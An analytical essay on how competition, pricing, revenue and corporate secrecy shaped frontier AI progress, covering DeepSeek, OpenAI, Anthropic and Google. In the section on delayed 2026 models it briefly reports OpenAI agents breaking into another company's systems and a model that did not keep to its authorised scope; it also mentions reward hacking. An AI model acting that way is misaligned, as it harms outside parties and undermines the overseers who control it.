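DeepSeek cut its price because it had already developed a more efficient method. V2 introduced the compressed memory for earlier tokens that DeepSeek-V3 later used. DeepSeek reported that V2 needed 93% less of this memory than its previous large model and could produce text almost six times as fast. That July, the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese publication 36Kr that he had set the price slightly above cost and had not expected such a strong reaction. His hedge fund paid for the research, so DeepSeek was under little commercial pressure.

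The other Chinese companies cut their prices in response within about two weeks. That was too little time to invent anything, so they must have accepted lower profits, taken losses or passed on savings they had already made. Over the next two years, several of them adopted more efficient designs, and the design of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 closely followed that of DeepSeek-V3. The price war gave them a reason to do so, but so did American export controls, which made advanced chips scarce in China.

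OpenAI and Google were already undercutting each other in the United States, so DeepSeek was probably not the main cause of the 2024 price cuts there. Its influence was clearer in January 2025, after it released the reasoning model R1. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised what R1 could do for its price and promised to bring some of OpenAI's releases forward.

The o3 price cut is the closest match to the proposed mechanism. Google was selling Gemini 2.5 Pro for $1.25 per million input tokens, while OpenAI charged $10 for o3. OpenAI then lowered its price to $2 and said it was running the same model on more efficient software. Both a rival's price and OpenAI's engineering had changed, which is the kind of evidence Mowery and Rosenberg asked for. However, OpenAI would have wanted the savings anyway, and only its staff know whether Google's price made the work more urgent.

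### How fast prices have fallen

Epoch AI tracked the price of reaching several fixed scores on six benchmarks. For each score, it found the cheapest model that could reach it at each date, then fitted a trend to the prices. Prices fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, with a median of 50. In March 2023, a customer paid $37.50 per million tokens to match GPT-4 on a set of difficult science questions, counting three input tokens for every output token. By December 2024, Microsoft's small open-weight model Phi-4 scored higher for 12 cents per million.

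Some dates in this dataset are wrong. It lists Gemini 1.5 Flash at 13 cents from May 2024, but Google didn't cut the price to that level until August. This error could distort several of the trends. Epoch AI also left out reasoning models, because these models generate so many more tokens that a price per token is misleading.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) included reasoning models by multiplying the number of tokens each model used on a whole benchmark by the price per token. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. On the science questions, it fell by a factor of 31 a year for high scores and 1.7 for low ones.

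List prices have fallen more slowly. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates that the price of a token halves every 1.10 years for the cheapest class of model and every 1.55 years for the middle class, which means prices fall by factors of only 1.9 and 1.6 a year. List prices fall more slowly because companies often replace a model with a better one at a similar price. Customers then get much more for their money even if their bills don't fall, so it is hard to separate competition on price from competition on quality.

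### The cost of one exam

The price per token is a poor guide to the cost of a task because models can use very different numbers of tokens to get similar results. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a blog post about Epoch AI's data, describes two models that each answered about 27% of the questions correctly on a university-level mathematics exam. OpenAI's o4-mini, tested in April 2025 at a high reasoning setting, wrote 43 million tokens, while GPT-5.2, tested that December at a low setting, wrote 5 million.

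OpenAI charged $4.40 per million output tokens for o4-mini and $14 for GPT-5.2. Ignoring the questions themselves, which are short, the exam cost

43 × $4.40 ≈ $189 in April, and 5 × $14 = $70 in December.

The price per token more than tripled, yet the same result cost 63% less. At that rate, that cost would fall by a factor of about 4.4 in a year, slightly below Gundlach's range.

The newer model could also run at a higher setting, where it got more answers right but cost far more. The best available performance therefore became more expensive even as every fixed level of performance became cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model on a benchmark rose about 3- to 18-fold a year.

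On the science questions, about half of the improvement among the most cost-effective models coincided with higher spending per test. The share was much smaller for mathematics and programming. Adjusting for spending made no difference for the seven record-holding models on the science questions, but seven models are too few to settle the matter. If the first result is right, some of the apparent progress in AI comes from customers and companies paying for longer answers.

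### Did competition cause the fall in prices?

Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the effect of competition on prices from that of better technology. Anyone with suitable chips can sell access to an open-weight model, so its price should stay close to cost. If prices across all models fall faster than those of open-weight models, shrinking profit margins may explain the difference. They divided the open-weight trend by the yearly improvement in chip prices and attributed the rest to better methods.

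| Cause | Science questions: yearly fall | Mathematics: yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Better chips | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| Better methods | 3.2 times | 3.3 times |
| Thinner margins | 1.2 times | 2.5 times |
| All three multiplied | 5.3 times | 11.7 times |

Better methods contributed most in both columns. On a logarithmic scale, thinner margins account for about 9% of the fall in price for the science questions and 37% for mathematics, but the underlying estimates are very uncertain. For the science questions, the 90% ranges are 2.4 to 11.5 for all models and 2.2 to 9.6 for open-weight models. These ranges overlap so much that the true effect of margins could be zero.

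Other evidence on margins is mixed. Epoch AI found no clear sign that they had shrunk. The investment firm a16z argues that they did, because Meta and Mistral released open models that low-cost hosting companies could compete to sell. Chips may also have contributed more than the table suggests. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing capacity, because newer chips have better memory and connections.

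The last cause in the table covers only one way in which competition lowers prices. If a company loses customers to a cheaper rival and responds by inventing a more efficient method, the table counts the saving under better methods. The estimates therefore rule out the possibility that prices fell only because companies gave up excess profits, but they cannot show why researchers worked on efficiency. University groups did some of that work, including FlashAttention and vLLM.

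### How customers could improve a coding agent

The argument about usefulness also describes a feedback loop. Programmers pay for a coding tool, and the company learns from them where the tool fails. The company trains its next model on those tasks, more programmers buy the tool, and the revenue pays for more compute.

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to read a project's files, edit them, run tests and try again if the tests fail. Programming suits reinforcement learning because a computer can check much of the work. A developer can collect thousands of known bugs, have the model try to fix each one, and reward the fixes that pass the tests.

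Customers supply what tests cannot measure. Cursor, a company that sells a code editor, gave an unusually clear account of this in September 2025. Its editor suggests the next change while a programmer types. Cursor wanted it to stay silent unless the programmer had at least a 25% chance of accepting, so it used a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for silence. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for a suggestion is

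0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

which is positive only when *p* is above 25%. Cursor trained the model with policy gradients. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions and programmers accepted them 28% more often. With more than 400 million requests a day, the company could collect enough data for another training step in about two hours. No university has a comparable stream of working programmers to learn from.

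There is less evidence for larger coding agents. Anthropic, which sells the agent Claude Code, began in 2025 to train on the coding sessions of individual subscribers who allow it, but by default it does not train on business customers' data. It can still learn from businesses' complaints and purchases. How much this improves its models is not public.

Universities also helped direct this work. In 2023, researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago built SWE-bench, a set of real bugs from public software projects. For the next two years, companies used it, or a version OpenAI had cleaned up, as their main measure of coding ability. OpenAI concluded in February 2026 that the scores no longer meant much. Anthropic's best score rose from 33% in June 2024 to 49% that October, before Claude Code existed. The model became useful for programming before most of the revenue came in.

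### Anthropic's revenue and who paid for its compute

Anthropic's growth is the best financial evidence that usefulness matters. After each company passed $1 billion in annualised revenue, Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year and OpenAI's grew 3.4-fold, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic may already have been slowing down, since its revenue grew closer to sevenfold a year from July 2025 onwards. Anthropic says Claude Code alone was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year by February 2026.

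Anthropic first published detailed accounts in October 2026, when it filed to go public. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives the figures below, except those in the last column, which are revenue divided by operating costs.

| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Costs covered by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | $551 million | 7% |
| 2024 | $386 million | $2.98 billion | 11% |
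| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion | 36% |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $693 million | 96% |

Most of the $80.7 billion net loss in the headline of *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) is an accounting charge that arose because Anthropic's value went up, rather than a cost of running the company.

The table supports only part of the argument. Until 2026, Anthropic's revenue from customers fell far short of covering its research. Epoch AI puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure in 2023 at $433 million, more than ten times that year's revenue, and investors paid the difference. By the first half of 2026, customer revenue covered this spending, which had reached $8.9 billion, or 55% of revenue.

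Customers still mattered in the earlier years because their growing numbers persuaded investors to invest more. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and committed roughly $800 billion to compute. Those commitments far exceed what it now earns, so much of the money is a bet on future customers.

Anthropic's pricing also affects what it has reason to build. Most customers pay by usage, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, so an agent that can work usefully for hours brings in more revenue than one that stops after a minute. The five largest customers provide about a quarter of revenue, and the company warns that large customers could spend less or leave. Anthropic is therefore under strong commercial pressure, whatever its researchers' personal motives.

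Anthropic won those customers without having the most capable model overall. None of its models held first place on Epoch AI's index between September 2024 and June 2026, but its annual revenue grew almost twelvefold from 2024 to 2025. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index but did not lead in software engineering.

Besides serving customers, Anthropic works on coding because it hopes to use its models to build their successors, and it says in its filing that it will lose to rivals if it doesn't, according to Mowshowitz. An AI laboratory without customers would also have wanted a model that could program well. It would probably have trained models on bugs and tests at about the same time, but known less about what working programmers needed.

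### Have models improved faster?

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. It estimates each model's ability *C* and each benchmark's difficulty *D* together, so that it can compare models that took different tests. The predicted score is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *a* sets how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should get 50%. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, which came out about fourteen months later, at 150.

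According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The figures vary between editions, and Epoch AI changed its statistical method in November 2026, but the speed-up is large.

Rivalry also seems to have increased. GPT-4 led the index for about a year. From February 2024 to June 2026, the lead changed 17 times and the median leading model stayed at the top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. According to the article, competition may have become fiercer, or GPT-4 may have been so far ahead that rivals needed a year to catch up.

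The figure of 17 overstates the rivalry between companies. In Epoch AI's table of record-holding models, nine of the changes moved the lead to a different company. In the other eight, OpenAI replaced one of its own models. OpenAI had the top model for about 80% of the period, and only Anthropic and Google took the lead from it. Some changes were also too small to be sure of. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points, but its score could be off by a point or more in either direction.

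A company can replace its own model because it fears a rival, so the eight internal changes may still reflect competition. But they could equally come from a steady supply of better methods and more chips, and we cannot tell these explanations apart by counting leaders.

### Competition or reasoning models?

The main alternative to competition as an explanation for the speed-up is a change of method. Since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, the best score among reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. The same companies, with the same rivals, built both kinds, so if competition alone had caused the speed-up, the other models should have improved faster too. But companies moved their best people and much of their compute to reasoning models, which would have slowed progress on other models in any case.

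Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested several explanations by fitting curves to earlier data and checking their predictions against later data. Progress had sped up on three of four measures, and separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best overall. There was no speed-up on the fourth measure, WeirdML, which gives models unusual programming problems with five attempts and no outside tools. Companies have not concentrated on such problems in training.

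The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers. Customers also spend heavily on AI for programming, which is consistent with competition driving the progress. But few customers pay for AI that solves competition mathematics problems, and progress there was at least as striking. Unlike customer demand, ease of checking explains the progress in both fields.

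Timing does not settle the question either. The speed-up on the index dates from April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models and about sixteen months after ChatGPT's launch. Competition could plausibly take that long to have an effect, because a company needs time to raise money, order chips and train a large model. But larger training runs would be expected to produce about the same delay, whoever paid for them. The date is also an estimate from a noisy series, so a difference of a few months means little.

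Competition better explains the spread of reasoning models than their invention. Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic all released their own within six months of OpenAI's. Without rivals, OpenAI would have had less reason to improve its first model quickly, and customers would probably have waited longer for a second or cheaper one.

Release dates give the clearest sign of direct pressure. Google's Gemini 3 took the lead on 18 November 2025, and OpenAI declared a "code red" in response, as Fortune (2026) recounts. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 23 days after Gemini 3 took the lead. A company cannot plan and train a new frontier model in that time, so much of the work must have been under way already. The pressure probably affected the release date, the final tuning and which projects OpenAI's staff put aside to finish the model.

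### The AlphaFold team

Competition can also take people away from other research. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, won Demis Hassabis and John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. According to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*, the Financial Times reported in July 2026 that DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team, citing people familiar with the matter and an analysis of job moves.

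Most of the original authors had changed projects within a year, many to work connected with Gemini, Google's main language model, and nearly a quarter of the full-time core authors had left Google. Google was behind in coding and had moved Jumper, a Nobel laureate, from biology to help it catch up. He and a colleague, Jonas Adler, spent time on a team trying to improve AI coding before both left for Anthropic, as 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026) describes.

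Google disputes this account of its priorities. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads its AI research for science, said the science teams had widened their work without changing direction, and some AlphaFold authors did move to enzymes, genomics and nuclear fusion. Laboratories often break up a team when a project succeeds, and Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* says that AlphaFold had largely done the job its creators built it for and that outside researchers were already continuing the work.

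The following week, Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior AI researchers, gave a related reason for leaving the company. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), he told the New York Times that his new venture might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interests. He expected more freedom to pursue scientific discoveries outside a public company.

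Such moves could help or hurt frontier AI progress. Putting Jumper on coding may have improved coding models sooner. But AlphaFold came from several years of well-funded work on one scientific problem, and the Transformer and Chinchilla came from similar conditions. If competition leaves less room for that kind of work, methods it would have produced years later would go undeveloped, and no current benchmark could measure that loss.

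### The delayed models of 2026

In 2026 several companies delayed or withheld models that were ready, for different reasons, so the risk of falling behind does not always force a company to release a model immediately.

Google's delay was probably a failure to keep up. It presented Gemini 3.5 Pro in May and promised it for June, but missed that date and another in mid-July. Fortune connects the trouble at DeepMind with stalled models and burnt-out staff. Despite commercial pressure to release a strong model, Google could not produce one on time, and exhausting the staff may have slowed its progress.

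Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. Earlier that summer, OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into another company's systems. Meta also delayed a model that year over safety and security concerns, according to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

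These decisions count against the strongest claim about commercial pressure, since OpenAI gave up an early release while Anthropic and others were close behind. But caution can also be good business, because an agent that breaks into other companies' computers could drive away customers and bring in regulators. The delay may also have been short. By 17 November, Epoch AI had tested a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and ranked it as one of the two best models on its index.

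Anthropic's chief executive called in September for the industry to slow frontier development. In the company's later filing, as Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic commits to letting outside evaluators work inside the company but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

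## What happens to progress when companies stop publishing?

For most of the 2010s, companies published AI research almost as freely as universities did. The leading companies now keep the methods behind their best models secret. Their rivals have usually caught up within months, but the secrecy has hurt university researchers more because they depend more on published work.

### Why companies published

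Companies published partly because the researchers they wanted to hire insisted on it. When Facebook recruited Yann LeCun in 2013, he made open research a condition of joining. Apple kept its AI research secret and struggled to attract academics. It relented in December 2016, when its new head of AI research, Ruslan Salakhutdinov, told a conference that his staff could publish. OpenAI promised at its founding in 2015 to encourage its researchers to publish papers and code.

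Companies also benefited from sharing their tools. Google released the programming library TensorFlow in 2015, and Facebook released PyTorch soon afterwards. Outside programmers fixed bugs and added features for free, and new hires already knew the software. Neither company gave up much revenue, because both made their money from advertising.

Ideas moved quickly between companies and universities. In May 2015, Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland published a way to let signals bypass layers of a network, which made very deep networks easier to train. Microsoft's ResNet used a simpler version seven months later, and Google built the same kind of connection into every layer of the Transformer in 2017.

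Even when research was published, readers often couldn't repeat it. Gundersen and Kjensmo surveyed 400 papers from leading AI conferences between 2013 and 2016 and found that only about 6% came with code. Google also didn't release its largest image dataset.

### How the leading companies closed up

The first well-known case of withholding was GPT-2. In February 2019, OpenAI published a paper on the model but released only the smallest of four versions. It released larger ones in May and August and the full model in November, and looked for signs of misuse between releases. In August, before OpenAI's full release, two graduate students at Brown University released their own full-sized version, which they had trained from the published description with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

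OpenAI described GPT-3's design in 2020 but sold access instead of releasing the weights. Its GPT-4 report of March 2023 disclosed much less, omitting the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, data and training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that the company had been wrong to share its research so openly. Because secrecy served both aims, outsiders cannot tell which mattered more.

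Google changed course at about the same time. The Washington Post reported in May 2023 that Jeff Dean had told staff they would share papers only after turning the work into products. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported stricter publishing rules at DeepMind, citing seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) describes one of these rules, a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing.

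Publishing is probably no longer essential for recruiting researchers, at least for a company that offers valuable shares and work on the best models. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the details of their leading models secret, yet one data firm found that OpenAI hired 5.7 people for every departure and Anthropic 22. In the same data, DeepMind's ratio for research and engineering staff fell from about twelve in the second quarter of 2023 to about two in the third quarter of 2026. The firm suggests that DeepMind's publication rules may have contributed, but staff who spoke to Fortune gave other reasons, including rivals' pay and low morale.

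### How much companies disclose now

According to Stanford HAI, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models from 2025 without training code and made the code for only four open source. In 2020 the two groups were about equal. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also withheld the parameter count, dataset size and training time for several of the most resource-intensive models. A developer can explain a method in a paper without releasing code, as DeepSeek does, so the code figures somewhat overstate the secrecy.

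The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build their models, how the models behave and how people use them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The table shows the companies the paper lists as scoring lower than the year before.

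| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 |

The fall in the average score exaggerates how much companies' behaviour changed. Wan's team revised the questions in 2025 and added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, which all scored below average. Without those three, the 2025 average would have been about 46. Some companies, including Mistral and Anthropic, did not submit a report, so the team had to look for the information itself. But part of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

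Commercial pressure doesn't always favour secrecy. IBM scored 95 on the index, and companies that sell mainly to other businesses were considerably more open than the rest. Companies earn points for disclosing their data sources and usage policies, which business customers may ask for. The score is a weaker guide to whether a company shares research ideas that a competitor would want.

### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

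OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* announced the reasoning model o1 on 12 September 2024. It explained that large-scale reinforcement learning had taught the model to make better use of its written reasoning, or chain of thought. Charts showed accuracy rising with more training and with more computation per question. OpenAI did not publish the algorithm, the rewards or the data. It also hid the full chain of thought from users and listed competitive advantage among its reasons.

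Outsiders had to guess at what OpenAI hadn't published about o1. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, reported that observers thought OpenAI had trained the model on step-by-step examples from people. Four months later, DeepSeek showed that a model could learn to reason well without such examples, though o1 may still have used them.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models built on DeepSeek-V3. The first, R1-Zero, learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. For each question, it generated 16 answers, each with reasoning followed by a final result. A program checked the results by comparing mathematical answers with known solutions or running code against tests. The model received rewards for correct answers and for putting the reasoning and the result in the right places.

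Like REINFORCE, the training algorithm made above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely. It also scaled each answer's distance from the average by the spread of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If we ignore the reward for format, each correct answer scores 1 and each wrong answer scores 0. When four of the 16 answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. When only one is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a stronger effect. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question.

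DeepSeek updated the model 10,400 times, using 32 questions per update and about 5.3 million answers in total. It did not use a neural network to score the reasoning, because a model can learn to exploit errors in the scoring (reward hacking).

DeepSeek tested R1-Zero on AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. Its accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and to 86.7% when it answered each question 16 times and gave the most common result. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) records the 71.0% that the first version of the paper reported instead of 77.9%. During training, the model's answers also grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches.

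R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make the second model, R1, DeepSeek started with thousands of readable examples of reasoning and alternated between reinforcement learning and training on chosen answers. It also rewarded R1 for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered its performance but made it more useful to people. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, about the same as o1. DeepSeek later said this training cost about $294,000, not counting the base model, which had cost millions.

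### What other researchers reproduced and disputed

University groups began reproducing R1-Zero's method within days. Jiayi Pan and others at Berkeley trained a model with three billion parameters on a number puzzle for less than $30, and it learned to check and revise its attempts. A version with half a billion parameters only guessed. In April 2025, Luo, Tan and colleagues at Berkeley and the company Together AI released DeepCoder, which they claimed matched OpenAI's o3-mini at programming. But they started from a model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, so the project depended on DeepSeek's weights as well as its paper.

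Some of these groups questioned whether the training had taught the models to reason at all. Yue and colleagues, in a study led from Tsinghua University, tested models before and after training by having them answer each question many times, and counted a question as solved if any answer was correct. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models often solved more questions when given a hundred or more. On this evidence, reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already find occasionally. Much of the models' reasoning ability would then come from pre-training, which companies dominate.

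*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that this test rewards lucky guesses, because a model given hundreds of attempts can reach the right number through faulty reasoning. The trained models stayed ahead of the base models when only answers with correct reasoning counted. Researchers at Nvidia also found that much longer training let a model solve some problems that the original model could not solve in any number of attempts. The dispute is partly about how long the training lasts, so both sides may be right about the models they tested.

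Liu, Chen and colleagues, from the company Sea and two universities in Singapore, found that DeepSeek's base model sometimes checked its own work before any reinforcement learning. They also traced part of the growth in answer length to common versions of the reinforcement learning algorithm, which penalise each word of a long wrong answer less than each word of a short one. Outside researchers could not have examined OpenAI's o1 this way, because they had neither its method nor its weights.

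### Open weights and open science

Open weights alone don't show how a developer made a model. Open science also requires the data and code, so that others can repeat the work and find out why it succeeded.

| Model | Weights | Account of the method | Training code | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | No | Brief outline | No | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | Detailed paper | No | No |
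| Olmo 3 | Yes | Detailed paper | Yes | Yes |

Of the leading models on an openness index that Stanford HAI reproduces, only Olmo 3 and K2 Think scored any points for disclosing their pre-training data. Olmo 3 comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, and K2 Think comes from a university in Abu Dhabi.

In 2025, Shao and colleagues, led from the University of Washington, trained a math version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with random rewards. Its score on a standard set of math problems rose by 21 points, compared with 29 points for correct rewards. Random rewards did little for Olmo or Meta's Llama. Another group then showed that Qwen could often complete the test's questions from their opening words, which suggests that the questions were in its training data. Alibaba hasn't published that data, so nobody outside the company can check directly. Researchers who had tested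 their methods only on Qwen could easily have mistaken memorization for evidence that the methods worked.

Olmo is also fairly capable for its size. Stanford HAI reports that Olmo 3.1 Think, with 32 billion weights, gets results comparable to those of xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks, though Grok 4 has nearly 90 times as many weights. Stanford HAI credits careful selection of the training data. However, fully open science currently follows the frontier. Matching a 2025 model on several tests is much easier than leading the field, and Olmo's developers trained it partly on the output of other models.

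### How far behind are open-weight models?

Epoch AI estimates that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones on the Epoch Capabilities Index. An earlier estimate, for 2023 to 2025, was three months. To measure the lag on each day, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the last date when the leading model was not significantly better.

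That measure of catching up is generous because it can count an open model as level while its score is still lower. Requiring a higher score lengthens the lag to six months. The average gap was eight points, and the leading models gain about 15 points a year, so they take a little over six months to gain that much.

Benchmarks probably also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, a forum post comparing public and private tests, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. Closed companies also keep some of their strongest models private, so the index cannot include them.

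R1's scores on competition benchmarks made it look closer to the frontier than it was for ordinary work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, which is surely an exaggeration, but that the newer open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic rich.

### Does secrecy slow everyone down?

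Secrecy makes companies repeat one another's work. AI developers spend most of their computing budgets on experiments, not final training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Even MiniMax and Zhipu AI do so, though these two Chinese companies have much less compute than the leaders and a strong incentive to copy them. If five companies would each spend $1 billion to find the same improvement, the first to find it could save the others $4 billion by publishing. But a company that expected to publish would gain less from its research and might not fund it, a problem the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962.

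The opposing argument is that secrets don't last. Outsiders have caught up with several famous results quickly.

| Original | Follow-up | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Brown University students' version | 6 months |
| AlphaFold 2, late 2020 | RoseTTAFold, from a small academic team | 7 months |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Meta's Llama 3.1, with open weights | 16 months |
| o1, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 months |

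The follow-ups did not always match the originals. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a measure of protein structure, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that R1 didn't fully catch up with o1 on WeirdML, the set of unusual programming problems. The long delay after GPT-4 was probably due more to compute than to secrecy, because few organisations could afford such a large training run. Epoch AI roughly estimates that R1 took only a tenth as much compute as o1.

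An announcement alone can give rivals useful information. Once OpenAI had shown that reinforcement learning could produce a strong reasoning model, rivals knew the approach was worth pursuing. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek described similar methods on the same day. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the basic result within about two weeks of the o1 announcement.

Ideas also spread when staff change companies. Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, according to Nolan. Developers can also copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to train smaller models to imitate R1, and one of these, with 32 billion weights, scored 72.6% on AIME. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers in much the same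 way.

These cases make secrecy look less effective than it is, because they include only the secrets that outsiders eventually matched. A company may have been using an unannounced method for years without anyone outside knowing to look for it. Secrecy could therefore slow progress most when it hides early ideas whose value is not yet obvious. If Google had used the Transformer only inside its translation service, OpenAI would not have learned what to build from the better translations, and GPT-1 would probably have come later.

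The evidence suggests that other companies quickly rediscover the methods behind a famous new model. Universities benefit less because most leaks pass between companies. Researchers who leave universities for industry usually stay in industry, and few academics can afford to test a rumoured method on a large model. Secrecy has therefore probably slowed public understanding of AI more than it has slowed progress at the frontier.

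### Who gets the credit for secret work?

Universities and open companies can get too much credit when others keep their work secret, because historians usually date an idea from its first publication. In 1973, Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out an encryption method that three MIT researchers independently developed and published in 1977. The method is named after the MIT researchers, and GCHQ's work stayed secret until 1997. The same could happen with any AI method that a closed company found first.

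Secrecy can also hide how much companies rely on university research. The public knows that Meta used Stanford's direct preference optimisation in Llama 3 because Meta disclosed it. When a company doesn't publish its methods, it doesn't cite the research behind them, so people credit the company with everything in the model.

Both errors could affect the history of reasoning models. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls R1's approach influential and also cites Lambert and colleagues, who published a similar use of checkable rewards at Ai2 in November 2024, two months after o1 and two months before R1. OpenAI may have had the idea much earlier, since Reuters reported in November 2023 that an internal project, then called Q\*, could solve some mathematics problems.

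Yet OpenAI may have taken part of the idea from a university. In 2022, Zelikman and colleagues at Stanford and Google published the Self-Taught Reasoner, which trains a model on its own chains of reasoning that lead to correct answers. In July 2024, a source told Reuters that OpenAI's project, by then called Strawberry, resembled this method. If credit goes to whoever published first, it belongs to Stanford and Google, Ai2 or DeepSeek, depending on how one defines the method, even though OpenAI released the first product. Outsiders can't tell how much of o1 came from each group without OpenAI's internal records.

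## How does the answer change forecasts of AI progress?

If company spending drives progress, forecasters can predict some of it, because companies raise money and order chips before they train models. If progress depends on university ideas, the signs appear earlier but are much harder to interpret. The best-known recent forecasts rely almost entirely on company data.

### What to watch

Revenue is the easiest commercial sign to follow. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later. But investors, who expect future returns, fund more of the leading laboratories' research than customers do (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*). A failed funding round could therefore be an earlier warning than a fall in sales. Cancelled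 data centres are another sign. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

For universities, grants, doctoral places and the number of researchers who stay to teach all matter. The most direct measure would be the share of each new model's methods that came from outside the company, but companies keep most of that secret. The delay between academic research and its use in industry also varies widely. Attention went from a Montreal paper to Google's translation service in two years, while policy gradients took more than twenty to reach language models. Someone who sees fewer grants in 2026 therefore can't tell whether to expect the effect in 2028 or the late 2040s.

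### A simple research production function

Economists use a research production function to describe how fast new ideas appear, given the people and equipment looking for them. The version below simplifies one that Cunningham and colleagues take from the economist Charles Jones, and adds a term for outside ideas:

g = k × L^(1/3) × E^(2/3) / A + u

Here g is the growth in the efficiency of methods over a year. If g is 2, methods end the year three times as efficient as they began it. A is existing knowledge, measured by how efficiently current methods use training compute. L is the number of company researchers, E is the compute they have for experiments, and k is a constant. u is the growth from outside ideas, mainly from universities.

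Doubling the researchers alone raises the companies' part of the formula by 26%, and doubling the compute alone raises it by 59%. The exponents are loosely based on an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. Because the formula divides by A, companies need more researchers or compute for each further percentage gain as their methods improve. Existing knowledge can also make research easier, so a fuller model would give A its own exponent.

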